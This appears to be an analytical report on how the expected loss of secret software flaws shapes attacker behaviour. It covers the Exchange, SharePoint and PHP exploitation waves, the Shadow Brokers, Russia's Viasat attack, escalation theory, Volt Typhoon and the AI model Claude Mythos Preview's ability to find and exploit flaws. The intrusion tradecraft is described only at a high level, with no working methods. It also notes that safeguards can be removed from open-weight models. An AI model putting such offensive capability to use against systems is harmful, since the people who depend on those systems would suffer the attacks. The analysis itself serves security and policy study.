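Many organisations use Microsoft Exchange to run their own email servers. In December 2020 a researcher known as Orange Tsai, at the security firm DEVCORE, found a way to break into them. According to Risky Business' *Web shells everywhere*, Tsai told Microsoft on 5 January 2021, and Microsoft says that was when it first learned of the problem. But the security firm Volexity later dated the earliest intrusions it had seen to 3 January, and DomainTools cites reports of activity as far back as November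 2020.

The attackers were selective at first. The Danish firm Dubex caught them on a client's servers on 18 January and stopped them before they did any harm. Dubex told SearchSecurity that they seemed to be targeting a small number of specific organisations, most likely to spy on them. It alerted Microsoft on 27 January, and Volexity did the same on 2 February. Microsoft later attributed the attacks to a Chinese group it called Hafnium.

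Microsoft told DEVCORE on 18 February that it planned to release the patches on 9 March, and on 27 February that they were almost ready, according to Unit 42. That weekend, several companies noticed widespread scanning for Exchange servers. Microsoft released the patches on 2 March, a week early. A day later it emerged that attackers had broken into tens of thousands of servers, according to ITPro's *Microsoft was warned about Exchange Server flaws two months ago*. On 8 March KrebsOnSecurity (2021) put the number in the hundreds of thousands.

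The second figure is higher at least partly because the attacks continued after the patch. Someone who has never heard of a flaw can find it by comparing the old and new versions of a program, and many organisations take days or weeks to install a fix. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many servers attackers entered in the last days before the patch.

The attackers' shift from a few targets to a great many is what we would expect if they feared losing the flaw. The computer scientist Nick Weaver, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, thought the attackers either knew or guessed that the exploits would soon be worthless. They could have guessed this without much difficulty, because Microsoft normally releases patches on the second Tuesday of each month and they could see that Dubex had caught them in January.

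They also left a backdoor, a hidden way back in, on the servers they entered. The patch would not remove it, so the attackers might keep their access after the exploit stopped working. They could do this on thousands of servers with little extra effort and decide later which ones were worth searching. "Use it or lose it" describes this imperfectly, since using the exploit let the attackers keep some of the access they would have lost.

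Fear of losing the flaws does not explain how other groups obtained them. At least ten well-resourced hacking groups used the Exchange flaws, and some had them before the patch, according to ReliaQuest. Microsoft investigated whether a leak had caused the surge, according to a news report that Dissent (2021) summarises in *Hackers Rushed in as Microsoft Raced to Avert Mass Cyber-Attack*. A leak from Microsoft or its partners could explain the newcomers in late February, but not the intrusions of 3 January, when Microsoft had nothing to leak. The first group must have found the flaws itself or obtained them some other way, perhaps by stealing Tsai's work. If the reports of activity in November are right, theft from Tsai is also unlikely, because Tsai had not yet found the flaws. Herr and colleagues found that rediscoveries often come within a month, which makes it more plausible that two parties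 found the flaws so close together.

The original group may also have shared the exploit. Sharing is normally risky because each new user makes discovery more likely, but the owner has little left to protect once a patch is due. If the group did share it, the newcomers were also a result of the closing window. No public evidence settles whether this happened.

Microsoft released the patch a week early because reports of attacks were increasing, according to SearchSecurity. The scanning began three days before the actual release but ten days before the planned one, so the surge looks closer to the deadline than it was. Anyone who measures the gap between attacks and patches across many flaws would need to correct for this, because a surge can lead a vendor to release a patch early, which makes the surge look like a reaction to the coming patch.

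### SharePoint, 2025

In May 2025 a researcher broke into SharePoint, a Microsoft program that organisations use to store and share documents, at a public hacking contest in Berlin. Anyone who followed the contest could therefore expect a fix. Microsoft's Active Protections Program warns selected security firms about coming patches if they agree to keep the details secret. Microsoft sent warnings about SharePoint on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and the first attempted attacks came on 7 July, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Investigates Possible MAPP Leak After SharePoint Hacks*. Microsoft released a patch the next day.

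Accounts differ on how much notice the firms receive. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, says they usually get two weeks, while The Morning Telegraph reports that most members get 24 hours and a smaller group gets five days. All three match the SharePoint dates, which fell fourteen days, five days and one day before the patch. If the warnings did go out in stages, the attacks began on the day the largest group of firms learned of the flaws.

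ProPublica reports that the patch of 8 July did not stop the attackers. Microsoft had to release emergency updates between 20 and 22 July. On 22 July Microsoft accused three Chinese hacking groups of the attacks, two of them with government ties, according to Bloomberg Government's *SharePoint Hacks Turn Up Heat on Microsoft's Cyber Overhaul* (2025). The attackers had broken into more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons.

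Three days later, Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from its warning programme. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a member of the programme, said the possibility had "certainly crossed our minds". Some countries, including China, require firms to report flaws to the government, so a firm there could have passed on the details by obeying the law. In August Microsoft reportedly stopped sending working exploit code to firms in those countries.

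The dates are good circumstantial evidence of a leak. The new policy adds little to that evidence, since Microsoft could have adopted it as a precaution without finding who was responsible. The attackers may also have found the flaw independently, because the contest had shown everyone that SharePoint had a serious one. Fear of losing the flaw is a weaker explanation here than for Exchange, because the reports describe no earlier period of quiet use, and so no attacker is known to have sped up as the patch approached.

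The mass attacks came after the July patch, so fear of that patch cannot explain them either. An incomplete patch helps attackers by showing them which part of the program is faulty while still leaving a way in. The attackers may have hurried because they expected a better patch to follow, but they may just as well have attacked in late July because they had only then learned how.

### PHP, 2026

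About 70 per cent of websites run on PHP, a programming language. In 2024 one of its developers noticed a fault in how it handled memory, but nobody could find a way to exploit it, and work on a fix repeatedly stalled. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported that an outsider could use the fault to take control of a server, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The foundation, which supports PHP's development, planned to release patches on 22 October. The largest hosting companies received them in advance.

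Riley (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that Amazon's decoy servers, which record attempted break-ins, logged the first attempt to use the PHP flaws on 17 October. More attempts followed in the hours before the patches were released, and they varied enough for Amazon to suspect more than one attacker. Amazon does not know how the earliest attacker learned of the flaws, or whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real server.

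The embargo broke down on 20 October, when the flaws' official reference numbers began to circulate online. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and the software distributor Chainguard released the fix before everyone else (Greig 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The foundation brought the patches forward by a day, to 21 October.

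None of this can explain the attempt of 17 October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks the earliest attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Theft is plausible because many companies knew about the flaws by then. Independent discovery is also plausible, since in August the security firm Wiz also reported ways to exploit the fault. Calif and OpenAI reported it on the same day, but this is weaker evidence of independent discovery than it seems, because Calif was working in a programme run by OpenAI. An attacker may also have needed only a hint. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of what it was about.

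There is little sign that anyone rushed to use the PHP flaws before losing them. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to exploit them in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the end of the day. The hourly rate rose at least tenfold once the flaws were public. Most of these attackers were reacting to the announcement, and few succeeded. On 22 October the security company Defiant knew of no confirmed break-in among the more than five million websites it protects. A week later another company, GreyNoise, had counted at least six successful attacks.

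The most serious known campaign also came after the patch. According to the security company Dream, a suspected Chinese group broke into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). The group had selected 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea from about 19,000 firewalls. On 22 of the 24, it only left itself a way to return, much as the Exchange attackers had. It continued its attack on the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation linked to the American government. Dream thinks the group developed its exploit independently. If the group had the exploit before 21 October, it either didn't attack before the patch or attacked without anyone noticing.

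Attackers can still exploit a flaw after a patch is released, but only on systems that haven't installed it. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never receive the fix, partly because PHP no longer updates older versions. Amazon now argues that owners should install patches within hours, because attackers act too quickly for the usual limits of 7 or 30 days.

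### The Shadow Brokers

An owner can also lose its exploits to a thief. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA). In January 2017 the group advertised a collection of Windows tools for sale, which gave the NSA a good idea of what it was about to lose. The most valuable was EternalBlue, which the agency had reportedly used for more than five years. On 14 March Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. The Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

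The NSA could no longer choose when to use EternalBlue next, but it had at least two months to use it more widely before the patch. Nobody has documented a burst of American attacks in that period, though this is weak evidence of restraint because secret attacks would be hard to detect. Stronger evidence is that the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which destroyed the tool's remaining value to protect the many American computers that ran Windows. That fits Moore and colleagues' model of when states report flaws.

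Other governments then used the tools the NSA had lost. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The patch was two months old by then, but many organisations had not installed it.

### Wider use, not war

The Exchange attacks are the best evidence that attackers use a flaw more widely when they expect to lose it, but they can't establish how often this happens. Microsoft patches dozens of flaws in an ordinary month, most without any known rush of attacks beforehand. Few people write about those flaws, but a fair test would have to include them.

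None of the surges led to armed conflict. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete backdoors from hundreds of American Exchange servers, and in July the United States and its allies publicly blamed China for the Exchange attacks. The SharePoint attacks led to accusations, emergency patches and a change in what Microsoft tells Chinese firms.

Unlike an army in decline, an attacker whose exploit will soon stop working can use it against thousands of smaller targets, most of which it would otherwise have left alone. The Exchange attackers could do this without giving up any other weapon or exposing their country to invasion. Losing the exploit would have made spying harder for a time, but it would not have given China a new reason to start a war.

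## Ukraine in 2022 and the danger of cyber operations in a crisis

In February 2022 Russia's military hackers had to time their work around an invasion rather than the release of a patch. Their campaign is the best evidence on how a state uses hidden access once it has decided to fight. It is much weaker evidence on whether the fear of losing such access could lead a state to fight. Scholars have had to study that question through peacetime disputes, wargames and argument.

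### The Viasat attack

The American company Viasat sold internet access across Europe and the Middle East through the KA-SAT satellite. Ukrainian military and police units were among the users, according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, the hackers tried to log in to the network's management centre in Turin at 5 p.m. on 23 February, failed several times and then succeeded. They found servers that showed how many modems were online, and a few hours later they reached a server that sent software to the modems.

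The attack began shortly after 3 a.m. Universal Time on 24 February with a flood of traffic from modems inside Ukraine, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). At about 4.15, modems across Europe began dropping off the network, and they continued to do so for some 45 minutes, because the hackers had sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. Between 40,000 and 45,000 modems went offline. Russian troops crossed the border about an hour after the attack started.

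The hackers who attacked Viasat did not need a zero-day. The company first blamed a misconfigured remote-access device, but its security chief later said it still did not know how they had got in. The invasion set the timing of the attack, and there is no sign that Russia hurried because old access was about to expire, since the known break-in came only about eleven hours before the attack. The hackers understood parts of the network very well, which suggests they had studied it earlier, although the political scientist Thomas Rid, quoted by CyberScoop, thought the attack had needed less preparation than people assumed.

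Viasat largely stabilized the network within hours and fully stabilized it within days, but many customers stayed offline longer. The hackers used hijacked modems to keep others from reconnecting, and when Viasat blocked this, they targeted particular terminals. By the end of March, the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The damage spread well beyond Ukraine. About 5,800 German wind turbines lost their remote connection, as MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) reported, though they kept turning.

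The effect of the Viasat hack on Ukraine's army is disputed. In March 2022 the Ukrainian official Victor Zhora spoke of "a really huge loss in communications", and many journalists assumed he meant military communications. He later said in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that satellite links were only the army's backup and that its landlines had kept working. Critics replied that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military said it had too few Viasat terminals for the loss to matter much.

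Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, takes a middle position. Ukrainian commanders near Kyiv described a severe loss of communications in the first days, which they attributed to jamming, and Bateman thinks it plausible that the hack made this worse. That seems the fairest reading. Even a modest gain would have made the operation worthwhile, since it took few resources compared with an invasion and Russia had no reason to save it for later.

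### Why the later attacks mattered less

The Viasat attack was part of a larger wave of cyberattacks at the start of the invasion. Hours earlier, hackers had released a *wiper*, a program that deletes a computer's data, on Ukrainian government machines. By late June, Microsoft had found eight kinds of destructive program used against 48 Ukrainian organisations. The security firm Talos listed only eight important wiper attacks by states worldwide between 2012 and 2018. But Microsoft's counts, collected by Bateman, show that most of Russia's effort came at the start.

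| Period in 2022 | Destructive attacks on Ukrainian organisations |
|---|---|
| First week of the war | 22 organisations |
| Next five weeks | about 3 a week |
| Mid-April to late June | about 1 a week |
| August and September | few or none |
| October | a small rise |

Russia seems to have used up much of what it had prepared. Microsoft saw four new destructive programs in the first week and none between early April and late June. The security firm Mandiant noticed the hackers turning to quicker methods and making more mistakes. Ukraine also had years of practice defending its networks and a lot of help from foreign governments and companies.

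Missiles also made hacking less useful. In April, Russian hackers tried to cut off electricity to as many as two million people, but defenders stopped the attack while it was in progress. In November, physical strikes on the grid left 4.5 million people without power. A state willing to bomb a power station gains little from being able to switch it off remotely, unless it wants to keep the station intact or hide its role.

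Later figures show a similar decline in serious attacks, though not in hacking as a whole. *Offensive Cyber Operations and Combat Effectiveness After Ukraine* (Soesanto and Gajos, 2025) reports that Ukraine recorded 997 critical and high-severity incidents in 2022, 367 in 2023 and 48 in the first half of 2024. The paper calls this a 95 per cent fall, but that compares half a year with a full one, and at the same pace over twelve months the fall would be about 90 per cent. Total incidents grew by 60 per cent between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, as Russia looked for intelligence it could use on the battlefield.

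Russia could still prepare a damaging attack when it had time. In December 2023 its hackers took down Kyivstar, a large Ukrainian telephone company. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the company's network since at least May. Soesanto and Gajos knew of no comparable success in the two years that followed. They argue that in a long war the number of operations matters more than the quality of any single one, because defenders learn and the most important systems become harder to enter.

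Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about the limits of cyber operations in war, including Pedersen and Jacobsen in their 2024 study *Narrow windows of opportunity*. According to the German research institute SWP, hacking is hard to combine with conventional fighting because its effects are uncertain, malware takes time to write and the two kinds of operation move at different speeds. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) finds that states mostly use the two separately, partly because they serve different political purposes. The pattern does not seem limited to Russia. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren't* argues that cyber operations also had no meaningful effect on the battlefield in the conflict between Israel and Iran, although both states are among the most capable in cyber operations.

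Access prepared in advance is therefore most useful in the first hours of a war, before defenders have replaced equipment and begun to search their networks. A government that has already chosen war has a strong reason to use its access at once. Russia's behaviour fits that reasoning, but nobody has shown that Russia invaded Ukraine because it feared losing access to networks in Turin or Kyiv.

### The case that perishable access is dangerous

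Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, accept that cyber operations have usually calmed disputes in peacetime. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people and approved a cyber operation instead. Iran did not respond with force. But Healey and Jervis think this calm may depend on the major powers having had little reason to fight each other since 1991.

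They expect the effect to reverse in an acute crisis, and call this reversal the "escalation inversion". A government that thinks war is likely will expect its rival to start closing holes in its networks, so it may have to use the tools it has been saving or lose them. The rival faces the same choice. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, told them that the incentives to open a war with a major attack on computers and satellites, and to do so before the enemy does, "are enormous". Leaders may also wrongly regard such an attack as a safe first move because it may kill nobody.

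Healey and Jervis draw a comparison with Japan's position in December 1941. They argue that a country with secret torpedoes that work in shallow harbours would want to use them before the enemy found a defence. The comparison helps explain how a country carries out a surprise attack, but is less useful for explaining why it attacks. Japan went to war because it was running out of oil and faced a growing American navy. The torpedoes affected how it attacked Pearl Harbor, but would not have given it a reason to fight if oil had kept arriving.

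They also suggest that cyber capabilities could play the same role in a third world war as railway mobilisation timetables did in the first. The historian Francis Gavin wrote an essay about this analogy, *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017). In July 1914 the timetables left governments less time to negotiate, but only after Germany and Austria-Hungary had chosen to risk a war. If the analogy holds, expiring cyber access could shorten a crisis and make it harder to stop, but something else would have to cause the crisis.

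Hidden access also differs from railways in how visible it is. Germany felt pressure to respond because it could see Russia preparing to mobilise, but a government feels no such pressure from an intruder it does not know about, so the danger begins when it finds one.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) examines an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Most sophisticated cyber attacks require the attacker to enter the target's network in advance, map it, and secure a way back in. Spies do much the same things. If China found American intruders in one of its military networks during a dispute over Taiwan, it might correctly conclude that they were preparing an attack and strike first. It might also strike first because it mistook spying for preparation for an attack.

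Either decision would be a preemptive attack, and the victim would not need to be in long-term decline. Buchanan and Cunningham found that American policymakers recognised the risk of such a mistake. Chinese writers acknowledged that preparation is hard to distinguish from an attack, but did not discuss how this might lead to escalation. The two countries also had no crisis hotline for cyber incidents and little prospect of official talks.

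Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that the risk "cannot be dismissed". Their evidence does not support a stronger claim. The last serious military crisis between the two countries was in 2001, before either had much ability to carry out cyberattacks, so they relied on official statements, doctrine and how each side organises its forces. They admit that someone could read the same evidence as showing that cyber technology adds no such risk.

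### The case that it is not

In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue that a state in a crisis will often lack access to the targets it wants to attack, because gaining access takes months or years. Even with access, the effects of an attack are uncertain and often small. An attack may also reveal secret methods and cause the state to lose a source of intelligence. If the damage is limited, the victim is unlikely to respond with military force.

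In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours, and nobody is reported to have died. By comparison, Hurricane Sandy left more than 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012, some for weeks, and about 50 people died as a result of the long outages. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage, yet no victim treated it as an act of war. In the two known cases in which a state answered hacking with physical force, the targets were non-state groups. The United States struck Islamic State in 2015, and Israel struck Hamas in 2019.

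Borghard and Lonergan accept that cyber tools expire quickly. In 2019 General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, said they "rarely last 6 months". If six months were the average life and the risk were constant, a tool would have about a 14 per cent chance of surviving a year. In Axelrod and Iliev's die example, its owner should use it whatever the roll. But Borghard and Lonergan describe cyber operations as "use it *and* lose it", because using a tool almost guarantees its loss. They think the need to find new access would create pauses in which leaders could negotiate.

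That reply is persuasive for a dispute fought only with computers. In a crisis where armies are also ready to move, an attacker may need its access to work only once, as Russia did with Viasat, and a pause afterwards would not help a country already under invasion. Borghard and Lonergan mainly explain why victims do not escalate, whereas Healey and Jervis worry that the side with access might strike first. Both arguments could be right, and Borghard and Lonergan concede that a closing window may tempt leaders when the stakes are high.

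### Evidence from disputes and wargames

Brandon Valeriano and colleagues studied cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Rivals mostly responded to minor incidents, and their responses were usually about as severe as the original attack. This is good evidence about ordinary competition, but Fischerkeller points out in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?* that it is poor evidence about crises, because the data don't include any. An earlier comparison found that even among conventional military disputes, only 23 per cent involved a crisis.

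In the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used simulations to argue that cyber options can help leaders calm a crisis. Fischerkeller objects to the design, in which participants first said whether they wanted to escalate, respond in proportion or de-escalate, and only then saw a list of options that the researchers had already labelled. The exercise could show that people who wanted to de-escalate liked certain cyber options, but not whether the other side would have de-escalated in response.

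Jacquelyn Schneider's study of wargames at the US Naval War College addresses the question more directly. The games ran from 2011 to 2016 and put 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders into crisis scenarios with different opponents and levels of severity. Players could use any instrument of national power. In five of the six games, they launched cyber attacks only after attacking with conventional weapons. Many explained that they feared a cyber attack might lead to nuclear war.

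This is the best available evidence against a rush to use perishable access, since the players had the tools and faced a crisis but still held back. But their reason is less reassuring, because leaders who consider cyber attacks highly escalatory may react strongly when they suffer one. The players were also all American and knew their country had powerful conventional forces, while a weaker state might feel more need for a surprise attack. And no player risked losing a real foothold that had taken years to gain.

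A survey experiment by Schneider and Sarah Kreps found that Americans were much less willing to retaliate with force for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same result, such as a destroyed power plant. This supports Borghard and Lonergan's view of victims. Healey and Jervis draw the darker conclusion that an enemy who expected such restraint might feel freer to attack. The experiment did not test whether foreign leaders reason this way.

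### How much would lost access have to matter?

Suppose a government has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war while it holds its access and a 40 per cent chance without it. Under Powell's condition for war between patient states, this 10-point loss rules out every peaceful deal only if war would destroy less than about 9 per cent of the stakes. Few governments could expect a war between major powers to destroy so little. If the access were worth only 2 points, the limit would be about 2 per cent.

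With the earlier discount factor of 0.95, the limit for a 10-point loss would rise to about 58 per cent if the rival took as much as it could, as in Fearon's version. So the size of the loss alone does not rule out war.

Both figures depend on the assumption that the loss is permanent, which is the least realistic assumption for access. If the government expected to find an equally good way in after a year, a deal would be possible even on Fearon's terms, because its rival could compensate it for one year without access. An intruder can often replace a foothold in an office network, but replacing one in an isolated weapons system may take many years, so losing it would look more like a real shift in power.

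Ten points is also a high value for most access. Experts still disagree about whether the Viasat attack affected the fighting, even though it succeeded against a communications network on the first day of the war. A government that may lose its access also has easy alternatives to starting a war that a government with a declining army lacks. It can use the access for sabotage, as the makers of Stuxnet did, or keep spying and accept that it may lose the foothold.

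### Early warning and nuclear command

Access matters most when it threatens systems that the victim depends on for survival. If a state could blind its enemy's satellites or disable its command network, losing that ability might cut the state's chance of victory by 40 percentage points rather than 10. On Powell's terms, the limit would then rise to about 29 per cent.

The victim's fears are a greater danger. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that fear of cyber operations could create pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them, even if the operations would not work. As with Wohlstetter's bombers, the victim fears losing its means of retaliation, and replacing a piece of malware would not relieve that fear. Acton also notes that a government might mistake espionage in its nuclear systems for the start of an attack.

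Suppose a government would lose 100 units if its enemy struck first, 80 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither did. It should wait unless it thinks an enemy attack is more than 80 per cent likely. An unexplained failure in its warning system, combined with the discovery of an intruder, could push its estimate above that level even if no attack was coming. If striking first would limit its losses to 60 units instead of 80, the threshold would fall to 60 per cent.

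The prospect of destruction also restrains states less once a conventional war has begun, because some of the destruction has already happened and peace is no longer the obvious alternative. American and Chinese researchers examined this situation in a four-year project described in Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021). They worried that malware might spread beyond its intended targets, and that the people who run cyber operations rarely work with those responsible for nuclear weapons. They concluded that the two countries could reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

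### Volt Typhoon

China's hacking of American infrastructure is the most important known case of a state gaining access to networks in preparation for a possible war. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state group it called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of organisations in Guam, an island with major American military bases, and elsewhere in the United States. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water companies. They believed it was preparing to disrupt these services during a crisis or war, and said it had kept access to some victims for at least five years. China denied responsibility.

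Five years is far longer than Nakasone's six months, partly because the group mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on the victims' computers, which left little malware to find. The longest cases are not typical, but they show that some attackers keep access long enough to wait before using it. Access with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year would last five years about a third of the time.

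Borghard and Lonergan anticipated this kind of preparation in 2019, citing Russian malware found in American infrastructure. They argued that defenders would discover some of the access before a crisis and that attackers would struggle to keep the rest once fighting began. The American response to Volt Typhoon partly supports their argument, since China lost some of its access and neither country used force. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, removed malware from hundreds of American routers that the group had used to hide its activity. The agencies then published the group's methods so that other victims could look for it.

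Discovering Chinese intruders would be more dangerous during a confrontation over Taiwan. American officials who found them in a port's computers would want to remove them at once, but China might take a nationwide search as a sign that it would soon lose the rest of its access. It could then use what remained to delay American ships and aircraft. The United States could not be sure it had found every intruder. Searching in peacetime is safer, because China has less reason to use its access then and more time to accept the loss. Manual controls and spare equipment also help, because they limit what an attack could achieve even if defenders miss an intruder.

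## Claude Mythos and the shorter life of secret flaws

RAND's estimate of how long secret flaws last comes from a time when only people with rare skills could find them. On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could do much of this work by itself. Anyone holding an old zero-day now faced the risk that AI would find it too, while whoever had the best model could break into software that others could not. Both advantages were likely to shrink as software makers fixed the old zero-days and rivals got models that were just as good.

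### A model that finds and exploits flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security flaw. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. To stop many copies of the model from finding the same flaw, the researchers gave each one a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then filtered out flaws that were real but trivial.

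Mythos Preview found several dozen problems in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash any machine running the system. The improvement over earlier models was larger in writing exploits than in finding flaws. Anthropic's previous best model had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

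Outside evidence supports the claim about exploits better than the claim about finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured skill at writing exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. For finding flaws, it had to rely on what happened after the release. Compared with their 2025 baseline, 21 large organisations published 142 per cent more serious flaws in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

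It hardly matters to the owner of a zero-day whether someone else finds it because of better models or more spending. When searching is cheap, a secret flaw is at risk even if each new model is only slightly better than the last.

### Found faster than fixed

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme that gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other launch partners, and to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain important software. The company promised up to $100 million of free use. It expected others to develop similar models before long, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first.

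Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that within about six weeks the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain, and it publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The table gives the dashboard's figures for 2 November.

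| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The true share may be higher because Anthropic can miss unannounced fixes, and some of the reports were recent.

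The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes much lower, at 217, and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the difference to two counts that Anthropic publishes side by side. Anthropic's list of individual findings marks 217 as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes fixes released by maintainers who may never have answered the report. The larger figure is the better measure of how many flaws have a patch. Neither figure covers flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, so outsiders cannot measure the whole programme. Both critics have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells data on flaws and Cornelißen runs a smaller AI search service.

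VulnCheck is right that repairs are falling behind, whichever count one uses. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between 8 September and 2 November, but marked only 15 more as fixed. Checking takes much of the time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000 possible flaws the company had found by October. The new service lets maintainers receive findings directly, but they then have to do the checking themselves. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports, rated six as minor and had nine still to assess. Since 26 October they have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can read them too.

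A flaw that Anthropic has found is still usable if the maintainer has not repaired it. The owner of an old exploit therefore loses it more slowly than the number of discoveries suggests, but can no longer assume that nobody else knows about the flaw.

### How long the lead lasts

The best models are usually *closed*, meaning that people can use them only through the company that made them. The maker of an *open-weight* model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it, run it and remove its safeguards. The time it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones is roughly how long a company can keep a new hacking ability under control.

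In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put that delay at four to seven months. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as six to seven months behind. The two groups tested different models in different ways, so the October figure does not mean the gap had widened again. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, was probably closer to Mythos Preview. In June, Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend, so Mythos Preview led it by roughly four months, although the margins of error overlap.

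In *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, Joyce (2026), a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, predicted in April that adversaries would have similar abilities within six to eighteen months. Joyce has warned about automated searches for flaws since at least 2025. By June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were urging organisations to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers that the agencies no longer thought anyone could confine such abilities to well-meaning users.

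A six-month lead can last indefinitely if the leader keeps improving at the same pace as everyone else. Anthropic released a somewhat stronger model, Mythos 5, in June, and by October it was offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted security professionals. Powell's model implies that a steady lead gives nobody a reason to attack. But exclusive use of any particular level of ability is temporary. By autumn, an open-weight model may be able to write an exploit that only one model could write in April.

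The leader can use those months to attack or to repair its own side's software. Glasswing tried to repair software, but for open-source software the time was too short. Nearly seven months after the launch, seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch. Epoch AI found in October that even a repair can give attackers a brief opportunity. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before users receive them in an update. GLM-5.3 used those changes to produce working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

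### The case for using up old flaws

Soon after the Mythos announcement, the forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* raised the possibility that owners of secret flaws would rush to use them before AI found them. "Burning" a zero-day means using it in a way that will probably expose it. The post's author admits having no substantial background in cybersecurity, but people who know the field make similar arguments. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* predicts that companies will find and patch flaws that governments have kept secret for years, cutting off sources of intelligence.

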